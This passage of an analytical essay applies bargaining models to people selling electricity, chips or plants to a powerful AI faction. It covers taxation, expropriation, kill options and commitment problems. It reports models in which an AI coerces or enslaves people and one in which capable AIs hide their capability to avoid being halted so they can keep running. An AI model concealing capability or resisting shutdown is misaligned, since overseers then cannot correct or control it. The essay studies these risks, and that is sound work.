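The supply contract is safer only because the faction has to capture the plant, and the bargain may make that easier, because a faction that guards the town will have armed machines near the plant. The owners would be safer asking it to guard the roads and the border and to keep its machines away from the control room.

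They also have to protect what the crew knows. A lease lets the faction watch every adjustment and repair, so after a few years it may no longer need the crew. If the faction buys only electricity, it learns much less about how to generate it.

### An AI that taxes

It isn't obvious why a much stronger AI would pay for electricity at all. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson models an AI too strong for people to punish. In this version, they can't escape to a rival either. The AI doesn't care about their welfare, but it wants the zinc they produce. In each period it can buy the zinc, take all of it, or take part of it and leave people enough that it's worth their while to keep producing. Thompson calls this last option taxation, though people get nothing in return.

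If the AI takes everything, it gets S in the first period and a smaller amount, s, in every later one, because people who have lost everything have little reason to go on producing as much. If it taxes, it gets T in every period, which is less than S but more than s. Buying brings it least of all, so it never buys. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

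δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gains now by taking everything instead of taxing. The left-hand side is the discounted value of the output it would then lose. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI taxes as long as its discount factor is at least 4/8, or 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 60 to the AI and taking everything is worth 28.

Thompson expects a very capable AI to pass this test easily, since software with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead of it. That seems reasonable for an AI with no rivals, but a faction at war might not survive the year. With these figures, a faction whose discount factor was 0.9 before accounting for that risk would take everything if its chance of being destroyed within the year exceeded about 44 per cent. Thompson also warns against designing AI systems to care only about the near future,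 which some researchers have suggested to make them less likely to seek power. If such a system became powerful anyway, it would have less reason to leave people anything.

The owners of the power plant might get some protection from a taxing faction even without a promise, because the faction would lose revenue if its rival destroyed their town. But they would have no say in how much protection they got or how much electricity they gave up for it. Thompson suggests that the AI might accept a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share if this encouraged people to produce enough extra. People would have to believe the AI would keep to the cap before they produced more, which is the commitment problem again. Their best reason to believe it is that they would produce less if the AI broke the cap.

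### Payment before production

Thompson then considers a harder case, in which the AI has only one chance to take from people and so has no future revenue to protect. People move first, and can produce either a large surplus for trade or just enough to live on. The AI sees what they have done and decides whether to steal from them, trade with them or ignore them. If they have produced only enough to live on, trade means the AI pays now for goods they will make later. They then decide whether to make the goods, and if they don't, the AI takes what little they have.

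The table gives the payoffs, with a prime marking the people's. The AI's payoffs rank S > E > I > s, and the people's rank E′ > I′ > i′ > −h > −H. The discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery is β, which lies between 0 and 1.

| People produce | The AI | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surplus | steals it | S | −H |
| A surplus | buys it | E | E′ |
| A surplus | ignores them | I | I′ |
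| Enough to live on | steals it | s | −h |
| Enough to live on | ignores them | I | i′ |
| Enough to live on | pays in advance, and they deliver | βE | E′ |
| Enough to live on | pays in advance, and they don't deliver | βs | E′ − βh |

If people produce a surplus, the AI steals it, because S is its highest payoff. People foresee this and produce only enough to live on. Stealing that is worth less to the AI than ignoring them, so its real choice is between ignoring them and paying in advance. It expects them to deliver, since they would lose βh if they didn't. It therefore pays if βE is at least I, or

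β ≥ I/E

If trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, trading is worthwhile whenever β is at least 0.6. If ignoring them is worth 9.5, β must be at least 0.95. So an AI that hardly needs people will trade with them only if it is very patient.

The owners of the plant could use the same order of moves. The faction would guard the town for a month and then receive that month's electricity. If it failed to guard the town, the owners would have given it nothing. This order doesn't raise the most they can ask for. The faction protects them if β(v − r) ≥ c, which is the condition for yearly deliveries with β in place of δ, because in both cases the faction protects people now to get the next delivery.

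But the owners no longer have to make the first delivery on trust, and the arrangement no longer collapses when both sides know which delivery is last, because the faction has to provide protection before that one too. At the end, the owners are the ones tempted to cheat, since they have already been protected and could keep the electricity. In Thompson's model, the AI's power to punish them removes this temptation, but the payoffs leave out the effort that people would save by not producing. If the owners valued this saving more than what the AI could take from them, they would break their word, and the AI would not provide protection in advance.

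A more serious difficulty is that the plant already exists, so the faction can steal it. Thompson's model assumes that only people can produce, so its result applies to the owners only to the extent that the faction would struggle to capture the plant or run it without them. The owners could still run the plant at subsistence level, supplying only their own homes and hospitals. That would deny the faction electricity but wouldn't stop it from seizing the turbines.

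### Forced work

Withholding output also requires that the crew be free to stop work. A faction that held them or their families might force them to continue. In the taxation model, this coercion would raise s, the amount the AI can go on collecting after it has taken everything. With S at 10 and T at 6, the discount factor needed for restraint rises from 0.5 when s is 2 to 0.8 when s is 5 and about 0.95 when s is 5.8, and once s reaches 6, no amount of patience is enough.

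Thompson argues in his conclusion that the same logic covers enslavement. A slave-owner has a claim to someone's output and pays nothing for it. Torture reduces output, so a patient AI would avoid it, and would provide food, healthcare and education as far as these increased what it could extract over the long run. Thompson may be right that self-interest would shield people from "gratuitous cruelty", but it would not shield them from cruelty that increased output.

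It would also protect only the people whose work the faction wanted. A few hundred workers might run a power plant that serves a hundred thousand people, most of whom are children, pensioners or people with other jobs. The owners wanted protection for all of them. A slave-owning faction would look after the others only if the crew worked worse without them, and it might find threatening them easier.

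How well force works probably depends on the job. A faction could read a power plant's output from a meter and punish any shortfall, but it might not know whether a turbine had failed or an engineer had quietly damaged it. Chip-making is probably harder to force, because an error at one step may show up only much later and could have many causes. Workers in both jobs are protected by knowing more than their overseer, but they might soon lose that protection if the overseer is a very capable AI.

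### How foreign investors fared

Companies that open mines and oil fields abroad have long faced a similar problem. Before a company invests, the host government needs its money and skill, and the company can refuse to come. Once it has dug the mine, the company can't move it. The economist Raymond Vernon called this an "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. As Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) summarize it, the company's assets become hostages and the government imposes further conditions, from higher taxes to expropriation.

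A takeover can be polite, as when President Kaunda of Zambia invited foreign copper companies in August 1969 to sell the government 51 per cent of their shares. The companies had some warning. Minor reports in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity* that in December 1968 several of their officials had discussed a paper on a hypothetical takeover. They asked technical questions but did not object to the idea.

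Researchers have counted 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. One act could cover any number of firms in the same industry, country and year, so the number of firms affected may have been much larger. Of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries, 28 carried out 374 of these acts. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, found that seizures had become less common and thought they were unlikely to return soon. They increased again from the mid-1990s, though not to the level of the 1970s. Up to 2006, governments seized mines and oil operations more readily than other businesses, and the timing of seizures followed mineral prices. The theory would predict this timing, since a higher price makes a mine more valuable to whoever controls it.

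The power plant's owners would most like to know whether companies did better when they kept something the government could not seize. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that bargaining power shaped how companies and governments dealt with each other, but that manufacturers did not steadily lose it as mining and oil companies had. Power could shift to the government where the technology was mature and the factory was not closely tied to the company's operations elsewhere, but the company lost power very slowly, and might even gain some, where technology kept changing and production was spread across countries.

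Kobrin's notes point to a similar pattern within the oil industry. When drilling moved into deep and difficult waters and ageing fields needed more advanced methods, the oil companies regained some of their lost power. This is more persuasive than comparing mines with factories, because those differ in many other ways, including how much political resentment foreign ownership causes.

None of this directly measures whether companies that kept their know-how suffered fewer seizures. Kobrin measured a company's bargaining success by the share of the subsidiary it still owned, and he drew his sample from directories of firms operating in the 1980s, so it could not include factories that governments had already taken. A third of the subsidiaries were in Brazil or Mexico. The counts of expropriations are broken down by industry, not by what the company had kept back.

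Factors other than bargaining power also influenced seizures. Minor reassessed a study by David Jodice that measured how much of the foreign investment in natural resources each of 50 developing countries seized between 1968 and 1976. The strongest predictor was instability in the country's export earnings, followed by government revenue as a share of national income, a measure of the state's capacity. Jodice had also found a link with internal war, but when Minor repeated the analysis with the published data, war explained less than 7 per cent of the variation. The effect of state capacity fits the idea that governments seize what they are able to run, but the effect of unstable export earnings suggests that many governments seized assets because they were in economic trouble. A faction short of electricity might likewise seize a power plant, even if the plant would produce more in the long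 run under its owners.

Minor adds that many governments found the businesses they owned seldom performed well for long, and he expected this to make them reluctant to take on more. A faction may be similarly reluctant to seize a plant that is hard to run. But those governments learned this by taking businesses over, and a faction that overestimated its own skill could seize the plant and ruin it.

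The comparison probably makes the owners' position look better than it is. A government that seized a mine could frighten off other investors, and the company might have a powerful state behind it. The skills that companies kept were also hard to acquire, but an AI might learn them much faster than a ministry could.

Kobrin's findings suggest that owners could protect themselves by making their product in several places, each dependent on parts or knowledge from the others. A faction that captured one factory would then have little use for it. This precaution suits chips and machinery better than electricity, because a power plant needs little from elsewhere apart from fuel and spare parts.

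### Electricity, chips and robots

What the owners sell matters as much as who keeps the plant. The faction uses electricity as it arrives, so if the owners cut the supply, its data centres lose power once any batteries run out. But chips it has already received keep working for years after deliveries stop.

Durability alone weakens the faction's promise of protection only slightly. Suppose each yearly batch of chips lasts five years and the faction always has five batches in use, together worth 10 a year. If it defaults, it still has chips worth 8 next year and 6 the year after, and then it switches to its fallback. If protection costs 4 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, the faction keeps its promise as long as the fallback is worth at most about 5.2 a year. For electricity, the limit is 5.6. The difference is small because the old chips only delay the loss, and a patient faction still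 cares about later losses.

The danger is greater when the faction can use a product to make its own supply. Chips could help it design a chip factory, and robots could build one. Electricity would carry some of the same risk if the faction used it to run a generator factory. The owners might therefore prefer to sell electricity for computing but not for workshops, though they could hardly control what a data centre computed.

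Thompson suggests that an AI might still want human output even if it could make everything better itself. Its computing power might be worth more in advanced engineering than in making zinc, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to people. This is comparative advantage, and it is a sound argument for trade between parties who will both exist anyway. But people need land, food and electricity. If the faction could use those resources to run machines that produced more than the people did, it would do better without the people.

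Even a supply contract with no end date protects the owners only while the faction expects to need the output. Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might not want anything people make. He argues that the AI would then have little reason to steal from people, and that they might pay it to limit any harm its activities caused them. But if the AI no longer wanted their output, they would need something else to pay with.

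## What happens when each delivery makes the buyer stronger?

In the examples so far, the faction has needed the owners' electricity as much in the tenth year as in the first. But if it uses some of that electricity to build its own generators, it will need less each year. Suppose its fallback starts at zero and each yearly delivery raises it by 0.8. A delivery is still worth 10, protection still costs 4 a year and the discount factor is still 0.9, so the faction keeps its promise as long as its fallback is no more than about 5.56. The fallback is 4.8 after six deliveries. After the seventh it reaches 5.6, and the faction stops protecting the owners.

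The owners can work this out too, so they won't make the seventh delivery. The faction then has no reason to protect them after the sixth. The same reasoning rules out each earlier delivery, back to the first year, as it did when the owners had a fixed stock to sell.

This calculation leaves out the 0.8 that each delivery also adds to the faction's fallback in every later year, which gives the faction a reason to keep its promise longer. A faction that took this into account would protect the owners until it received the twelfth delivery, when it could almost do without them. The bargain would still unravel, because both sides could foresee the faction breaking its promise after the twelfth delivery as easily as after the seventh.

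The faction might promise to keep protecting the owners after it no longer needs them. Political scientists have studied why states in a similar position can't make such a promise believable.

### Promises from a rising power

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war is costly and some peaceful settlement would leave both of them better off. In one of his answers, a state that is growing stronger would like to promise its neighbour that it won't use its new strength to demand more, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise later. The neighbour may therefore attack while it still can, even if it doesn't expect the rising state ever to attack, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the other side is stronger. This can happen even if neither side has misjudged the other's strength or motives.

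*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Each side could secure something by fighting now, but because fighting is destructive, the two amounts add up to less than the total they are bargaining over. The difference is what the two sides together gain from peace. Bargaining fails if what the rising side could secure by force in the next period, discounted to today, exceeds what it could secure now by more than the gain from peace.

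Suppose the owners and the faction are dividing the output of a power plant, worth 1 a year, or 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. A fight would destroy a fifth of that total. The faction has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight today, so fighting is worth 2.4 to the faction and 5.6 to the owners, and peace would save the remaining 2. If the faction expects to be stronger next year, it can try to avoid a fight now by giving the owners this year's entire output and promising them a share of the rest. But the owners know that from next year the faction won't accept less than it could then take by force.

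If the faction's chance of winning will rise to 60 per cent, it will be able to take 4.8 by force. The most it can credibly offer the owners today is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 4.8), or about 5.7. They accept, because this is slightly more than they would get by fighting. If its chance will rise to 70 per cent, the most it can offer is about 5.0, and the owners fight. Peace is still possible at 70 per cent if the rise is slow enough. If the rise took two equal yearly steps, the faction could offer only about 5.5 in total, even if it gave the owners the entire output of both years, so they would fight. With three equal steps, it could offer about 5.9, which is more than they would get by fighting.

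Owners too weak to fight the faction could still refuse to sell to it. They also have an advantage over a growing state's neighbours, since the faction may be growing only because they supply it.

### Giving up strength a slice at a time

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models a situation closer to that of the seller and the AI faction, in which the thing that changes hands is a source of strength. Two states share a territory. In each round, one of them announces a new division, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. A war eliminates the loser. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous round, so a state that gives up land in one round is more likely to lose a war in the next.

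Fearon finds that war does not occur if the states can divide the land as finely as they like and small transfers change the odds of winning only slightly. One state demands a slice just small enough that the other would rather give it up than fight, then demands another in the next round.

Suppose a war would hurt the second state as much as losing the use of the whole territory for a year, the discount factor is 0.9, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Fearon's formula makes each slice 1 per cent of the territory. If land had no effect on strength, the first state would take 10 per cent at once and then stop. So when land brings power, the second state resists harder and gives up only a tenth as much in the first round. But the demands continue, and if each state began with half the land, the second has none left after fifty rounds.

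How far the demands go depends on how much each piece of land changes the odds. With the same costs and discount factor, Fearon's equations give these results for two states that start with equal shares:

| Effect of an extra 1% of the land on the chance of winning | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Half a percentage point | The first state's share approaches 70%, and the second keeps about 30% |
| One percentage point | The second state loses everything in 50 rounds |
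| Two percentage points | The second state loses everything in about 26 rounds |

When land has little effect on the odds of winning a war, a state that gives some up loses more of what it values than it does strength. It becomes readier to fight for what remains, and the demands gradually stop. When land has a large effect, the state faces the same choice after each concession, but with less strength to resist. Fearon calls the first case defence dominance and the second offence dominance.

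Most of this holds whichever state makes the demands. Fearon shows that similar patterns appear under any bargaining procedure that lets either side choose war, provided that land keeps moving in one direction and that each state would fight rather than accept some divisions permanently. Under defence dominance, the two sides approach a roughly equal division unless one starts with almost nothing. Under offence dominance, the side that starts with a clear advantage eliminates or nearly eliminates the other.

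In the model, a very weak state can survive if it proposes the division, because it can ask for a piece of land too small to be worth a war. Owners who had handed over nearly everything might keep a few towns for the same reason, but only if the faction would lose more than it gained by capturing them.

Real states often seize a small piece of territory without first demanding it. *Salami Tactics*, a study of how states expand while avoiding a major war, cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory this way as by making threats. The tactic works best when the other side would lose a lot by reversing each step and does not expect many more. A faction could connect one more data centre to the owners' power line and call it temporary. The owners would then have to decide whether to cut the supply and lose their protection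 over a single data centre.

### Electricity, computing capacity and factories

Fearon's peaceful result no longer holds if a small transfer can produce a large jump in strength. His example is a river that protects both sides until one of them gains a foothold on the far bank. A state may then refuse even a tiny concession, because the other side can't credibly promise not to use the advantage. He suggests that this may have contributed to the war between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin seems to have wanted some small Finnish islands for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to give them up, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more.

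In Fearon's model, a jump of any size in one side's chance of winning can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell points out that this is because the model makes the cost of war negligible to very patient states. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of everything the two sides could share, only a large jump is sure to cause one. By his formula, if war destroys a fifth, the jump would have to be 25 percentage points.

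Fearon wrote about land, so it takes some judgement to decide which of his cases applies to the assets a faction would want.

Electricity seems closest to the case with a stable division. Once the faction's data centres are running at full capacity, extra electricity adds little to its strength. Last year's electricity also doesn't make the faction stronger this year, except through whatever the faction built or learned with it.

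Computing capacity is more dangerous to hand over in slices because it accumulates. A faction could use its existing chips to find ways to get more out of the next batch, and in an even contest with its rival, a small advantage might grow. That would resemble offence dominance. But the owners' main concern is the faction's odds of defeating them. If it could already do so easily, another batch of chips would barely change those odds, but the owners would still be in danger. In Fearon's model, a state that is weak enough gives up everything at once when its opponent demands it, because it would almost certainly lose a war.

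The first few plants that people sold to the faction might hardly change its position, because a chip factory is of little use without specialized machines, chemicals and spare parts. The plant that completed the supply chain could make the faction self-sufficient. A group that owned all the plants could foresee this and refuse to sell the last one, though the faction might then try to seize it. If the plants had many owners, the owner of the last one the faction needed might not realize it was the last.

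### Independence at an unknown date

The bargain at the start of this section unravelled because both sides knew when the faction would stop needing the owners. In practice, neither side may know, especially if the faction's independence depends on a technical breakthrough. Suppose the faction has a chance, h, each year of becoming independent by the next year. This chance is the same whether or not the faction keeps its promise, and both sides will notice when it becomes independent. From then on, the owners' deliveries have no extra value to the faction, so it won't matter whether it kept its promise before.

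When the faction considers default, it therefore counts the loss of future deliveries only for years in which it would still need them. The chance that it will still need them next year is 1 − h, so δ(1 − h) takes the place of δ in the earlier condition:

v − r ≥ c/(δ(1 − h))

If the faction currently has no other source of electricity, r is zero and the condition becomes 10 ≥ 4/(0.9(1 − h)), which holds as long as h is no more than about 55 per cent. The promise ends as soon as the faction becomes independent, but until then it can hold despite a very high risk of independence next year. It could not hold if the faction were certain to become independent in seven years' time.

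| Yearly chance of independence (h) | Highest fallback at which the promise holds | Average years of protection | Chance that protection lasts into a tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 20 | 63% |
| 10% | 5.1 | 10 | 39% |
| 20% | 4.4 | 5 | 13% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2 | 0.2% |

The last two columns assume that the fallback stays below the limit until the faction becomes independent. If the chance of independence is 20 per cent a year, the faction might protect the owners faithfully for five years and then stop without warning. The owners could infer nothing from those five years about how it would behave afterwards.

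Good conduct would be even less informative if the faction could become independent only by using the owners' deliveries. If it broke its promise, it would then lose both the electricity and its chance of independence, so the prospect of no longer needing the owners would give it more reason to treat them well. If each delivery gives it a 10 per cent chance of becoming able to supply itself with 10 a year, the highest fallback at which it keeps its promise rises from 5.1 to about 7.7.

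### How much independence is too much?

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni asks how much an AI must depend on people for trade alone to keep them better off than they were without the AI. In his model, people and an AI that doesn't care about them divide a fixed quantity of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people receive enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise it keeps a fraction, θ, of its productivity, which measures its independence from 0 if it can produce nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them.

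People's cooperation is responsible for a share 1 − θ of what the AI can produce, so the AI will give up at most that share of the resources to secure it. Let x be the share that people need to be as well off as they were before AI, or the share that keeps them productive, if that is larger. Both sides can then gain from trade only if

θ < 1 − x

If people need 20 per cent of the resources, for example, trade can make them better off only while the AI would lose more than 20 per cent of its productivity without them.

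The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. If the AI becomes a thousand times more productive, it gains a thousand times as much from cooperation, but it can also produce a thousand times as much alone. A very capable AI that couldn't maintain its own power plants might therefore have more reason to trade with people than a less capable one that could. AI may also help people live as well as before on a smaller share of the resources. In the functional form that Mohseni uses for his calculations, people need 20 per cent of the resources if AI makes those resources five times as productive in their hands, and 10 per cent if it makes them ten times as productive. But once the AI is fully independent, it gains nothing by leaving people any share.

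Even below the limit, a good bargain is possible but not guaranteed. An AI with enough bargaining power will pay people just enough to keep them working or what they could get if bargaining failed, whichever is more. Either amount could leave them worse off than before AI. People who compete with one another to supply the AI will get even worse terms.

Mohseni then lets people halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI after a first period of trade and keep the terms they already have. They do so if they expect the next agreement to give them less. Both sides might have done better under some later division if the AI could have committed to it. The owners of the power plant could similarly halt by refusing to supply a generator factory.

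They would have to know when to do this, and the faction would have reason to mislead them. Another of Mohseni's results applies when highly capable AIs are not too common and people would halt any they recognized. If such an AI would lose less by hiding its capability than it can expect to gain by continuing to run, every highly capable AI hides it. Even an AI that cares about people does this if it values continuing to run, so concealment is not evidence of bad intentions. A faction close to self-sufficiency might likewise keep ordering spare parts after learning to make them itself.

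Mohseni concludes that trade will stop protecting people as AI becomes more capable. This assumes that AI will depend less on people as its capability grows, which he argues for but does not prove. He accepts that the dependence could last if new tasks for people keep appearing. He thinks it would end with AI that can do all the work people do and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing.

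Writing in 2026, he treats both as still to come. He recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. For the owners of the plant, this would mean estimating the faction's fallback. They would learn much less from its performance on difficult intellectual tasks, since it might design an excellent turbine long before it could build and repair one without people.

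### Bargaining over the speed of the shift

If the owners won't bargain because they fear a stronger faction, the faction could offer to limit its own growth. Chadefaux (2011) raises this objection to the standard theory in *Bargaining over power*. In his basic model, two states bargain over both a territory and the resources that determine who would win a war. The rising state can give up some of those resources now so that it cannot exploit its neighbour later. War then never occurs, however quickly power would otherwise have shifted.

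States have made agreements of this kind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five countries, including the fast-growing American navy, and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, the European Coal and Steel Community put French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. Chadefaux sees this as a way to let Germany's economy grow without letting the country rearm unnoticed. He thinks such restraint is more common than the historical record suggests, because states often hold back quietly to avoid alarming their rivals.

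The faction could make a similar agreement to leave electricity generation, or one essential step in making chips, to people. But its promise of protection would be credible only if it remained far from independence. Suppose it has a fallback of 5 and agrees to build no more generators. If it breaks the agreement and stops protecting the owners, they stop deliveries, and it gets 5 a year while it builds the generators it still needs. After that, it gets 10 a year without having to provide protection, compared with 6 a year under the agreement. At a discount factor of 0.9, it gains by breaking the agreement if it can finish building within twenty years.

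A lower fallback makes the agreement much more robust, because the faction would lose more while it was building. With a fallback of 4, the faction would break the agreement if it could become self-sufficient within twelve years; with no fallback, only if it could become self-sufficient within five. These figures don't include the cost of the new generators, which would give it somewhat more reason to comply. The owners would still do better to negotiate limits before the first delivery than after the faction had built half of what it needed.

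The buyer's rival is probably the greatest obstacle to such limits. Chadefaux shows that a state may prefer war to giving up resources if the concession would also weaken it against a third state. The buyer wants the plant because it is competing with a rival, so any limit that reassured the owners might also help that rival win. The buyer could accept a limit more easily if the rival accepted one too.

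Differences in patience can also prevent agreement. Chadefaux finds that when land is both valuable in itself and a source of strength, war becomes possible if the two sides discount the future differently, and agreement is hardest when the rising side is less patient. Electricity is also both valuable in itself and a source of strength. A faction in danger of defeat would want it immediately, while the owners would worry about the next several decades.

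Knowledge is difficult to include in any agreement because neither side can hand it back. Chadefaux considers this a minor problem between states because skill and morale win few wars without material resources. The same may be true of the faction, which could learn everything about making chips and still need a factory. The owners could probably see a factory more easily than they could inspect what an AI had learned. An agreement that limited factories would therefore be easier to check than one that limited research, at least until the faction could build a new factory before the owners noticed.

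Chadefaux also warns that a new leader may abandon an agreement that the old one meant to keep. A seller could have the same doubt whenever an AI faction replaced its main system with a newer version.

The plant's owners would still have to respond to any breach themselves. The Coal and Steel Community's authority could not physically enforce its rules, but it could give early warning when a country was breaking them. France could have used such a warning to rearm. The owners could only stop deliveries, so a warning would help them only if it came while the faction still needed the electricity.

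## Does a retained power to disable the asset protect the seller?

After a complete sale, the owners have no deliveries left to stop. They could still have some leverage if they retained a kill option, the power to disable the plant if the faction defaults. The option would secure the faction's promise, much as a car secures the loan that paid for it.

When a borrower defaults on an ordinary secured loan, the lender recovers something of value and the borrower loses it, as Gertler, Green and Wolfram explain in *Digital Collateral* (2021). A power to disable the asset would hurt the faction without returning anything to the sellers, so it helps them only if the threat keeps the faction from defaulting on its promise of protection.

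A faction that owns the plant outright saves 40 by defaulting. The plant's electricity is worth 10 a year to it, or 100 in total after discounting. If it has no other source, and the owners are certain to disable the plant at once, it would lose 100 to save 40. More generally, the faction gets v − c a year while it keeps its promise and r a year once the plant stops, so it keeps its promise if

v − r ≥ c

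For yearly deliveries the condition was v − r ≥ c/δ. The condition here is slightly easier to meet because the loss begins immediately instead of a year later. If protection costs 4, the promise holds for a fallback of up to 6, instead of about 5.6. A perfect kill option would therefore leave the owners in roughly the same position as keeping the plant and selling its electricity.

In practice, an option to disable the plant would protect the owners less than this. To protect them, it must still work when the faction is tempted to default, and they must notice the default in time. The faction must also believe that the owners would use the option, and it must be unable to replace the plant cheaply.

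### An option that weakens

The faction controls the site after the sale, so the owners can't be sure that the option will still work years later. Suppose it is certain to work on the day of the sale, and after that its chance of working falls by 20 per cent a year. The faction knows these odds and has no other source of electricity.

| Years after the sale | Chance that the option works | Expected loss from default | Net gain from defaulting then | Value of that gain on the day of the sale |
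|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | −60 | −60 |
| 4 | 41% | 41 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 33% | 33 | 7 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 21% | 21 | 19 | 9.1 |
| 9 | 13% | 13 | 27 | 10.3 |
| 11 | 9% | 9 | 31 | 9.9 |

The faction would first gain from defaulting in year five, but it would gain more by waiting. Each year of waiting costs it another 4 in protection and reduces the present value of its expected loss by 28 per cent, partly because the option weakens and partly because the loss would come later. Waiting is therefore worthwhile until the expected loss falls below about 14, in year nine. From year five to year eight, the faction would protect the owners only because it expected the option to weaken further.

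Even so, the owners would get nine years of protection. When they delivered in stages, a foreseeable end made the bargain fail from the start, because they could refuse to make the next delivery. Here they have already handed over the plant, and the faction would still lose by defaulting in the early years.

The option protects the owners much less if they are slow to notice a default, because it keeps weakening in the meantime and the faction keeps using the plant. If they took three years to notice, the faction's expected loss from defaulting on the first day would be only about 37, so it would gain by defaulting immediately. Gradual neglect could easily go unnoticed for that long.

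### Replacing the plant

Even if the seller's option to disable the plant never weakened, it wouldn't protect the seller if the faction could replace the plant cheaply. If a new plant took four years to build, the faction would lose electricity worth about 34, plus the cost of construction. It would gain by defaulting if construction cost less than about 5.6. If building took five years, the lost electricity would be worth 41, and the faction wouldn't gain by defaulting even if construction cost nothing.

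Mohseni's model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* treats the power to do damage as a separate source of leverage from the AI's dependence on people. Without that power, both sides could gain from trade only if the share of resources people needed, x, was less than 1 − θ, where θ was the AI's independence. If people can also destroy a fraction γ of the AI's full output when bargaining fails, the AI will accept giving them the share they need if

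x < 1 − θ + γ

For example, people might need 20 per cent of the resources when the AI would lose only 10 per cent of its productivity without people. Trade alone would not get them enough, but the power to destroy another 15 per cent would. If the AI's output grew tenfold and people could still do only the same absolute amount of damage, the share they could destroy, γ, would fall to 1.5 per cent, which would not be enough.

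A kill option on a power plant wouldn't necessarily weaken in this way, because a more productive faction would also lose more if the electricity stopped. But it would weaken as the faction built other plants, because a threat to disable one plant is serious when the faction has two but not when it has twenty.

### Would the owners use it?

Once the faction has defaulted, disabling the plant won't bring the guards back. It may provoke retaliation, and if the sellers' towns still draw power from the plant, it will also black out their hospitals. The sellers might well decide to leave it running for these reasons.

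Lenders face a milder version of this choice. *Default and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1998) studies how debt can give an entrepreneur a reason to pay out cash instead of keeping it. The creditor can seize the assets if the entrepreneur doesn't pay, but they are typically worth less to the creditor than to the entrepreneur, so the creditor often prefers to renegotiate. A disabled power plant is worth nothing to its former owners, so they would have even more reason to accept a worse deal. The faction could offer to protect only half of the towns it had promised to protect and expect the former owners to agree.

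The same problem arises in arms control. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argues that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In a 1961 article quoted by The Foreign Service Journal (2009), he wrote that "detecting violations is not enough". The responses he considered included military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement. The owners' option would only partly restore that situation, because it would take the plant away from the faction without returning it to the owners.

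The sellers might still disable the asset to deny electricity to a faction that had become their enemy, or because they were angry enough to accept the harm to themselves. They could also make the threat more believable by giving the decision to people beyond the faction's reach.

The faction's doubts about whether the seller would use the option have the same effect as doubts about whether it works. If the faction thinks the seller is 50 per cent likely to use it, defaulting first becomes better than keeping the agreement in year two instead of year five, and the best time to default is year six instead of year nine. If it thinks the likelihood is 25 per cent, defaulting is better from the start, and the best time is year three. In each case the faction waits until its overall chance of losing the plant is about 13 per cent. If it thinks the likelihood is 10 per cent, the overall chance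 is already below 13 per cent on the day of the sale, so the faction defaults at once.

### Suspension instead of destruction

The owners would find it easier to threaten something less drastic, such as shutting off part of the plant until the faction resumed protection. If the shutdown begins a year after the default, each year of default saves the faction 4 but loses it a share of the next year's electricity, the whole of which is worth 9 today. Shutting off 45 per cent of the plant would be enough to make default unprofitable.

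A threat to suspend the plant is also more believable than a threat to destroy it, because suspension might restore the owners' protection. If future protection is worth 80 to them and they would lose 10 from retaliation, destroying the plant gains them nothing to offset that loss. Suspending it is worthwhile if it has more than a one in eight chance of restoring the protection.

Gertler and colleagues tested reversible disabling in Uganda with Fenix International, a company that supplied household solar systems and lent money for school fees to customers who paid reliably. They randomly offered some customers a loan secured by the solar system, which the company could lock remotely when payments stopped and unlock when they resumed. Others received the same offer without the lock. Another group accepted the secured loan and then learned that the company had removed the lock. This let the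 researchers separate the lock's effect on borrowers' behaviour from its effect on who borrowed.

The lock raised the proportion of borrowers who repaid in full by 19 percentage points. About two-thirds of the improvement came from the stronger incentive to pay, and the rest from riskier customers turning the loan down. In the version published in 2024, Gertler and colleagues report that the lock also raised the lender's rate of return by 49 percentage points.

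The owners might similarly learn something if a faction refused a kill option. They would learn less if it accepted, because a faction that expected to outlast the option would accept it too.

The company used its lock often. The median household with a secured loan spent 50 of the first 200 days locked out, though some households may have chosen not to pay on days when they didn't need electricity. A lender can use a threat this freely when carrying it out does the lender little harm and the borrower can't retaliate. The owners of the power plant would have to use theirs far less often.

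In the model that accompanies the experiment, Gertler and colleagues find that a moderate lock can be better than a severe one, because a more effective lock destroys more value whenever the lender uses it. This matters most when borrowers miss payments through bad luck. A faction might fail to protect a town because a rival had just attacked in force. Cutting off the faction's electricity at that moment would weaken the owners' only defender, and if the owners had destroyed the plant instead, they couldn't correct the mistake.

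### What the buyer has to fear

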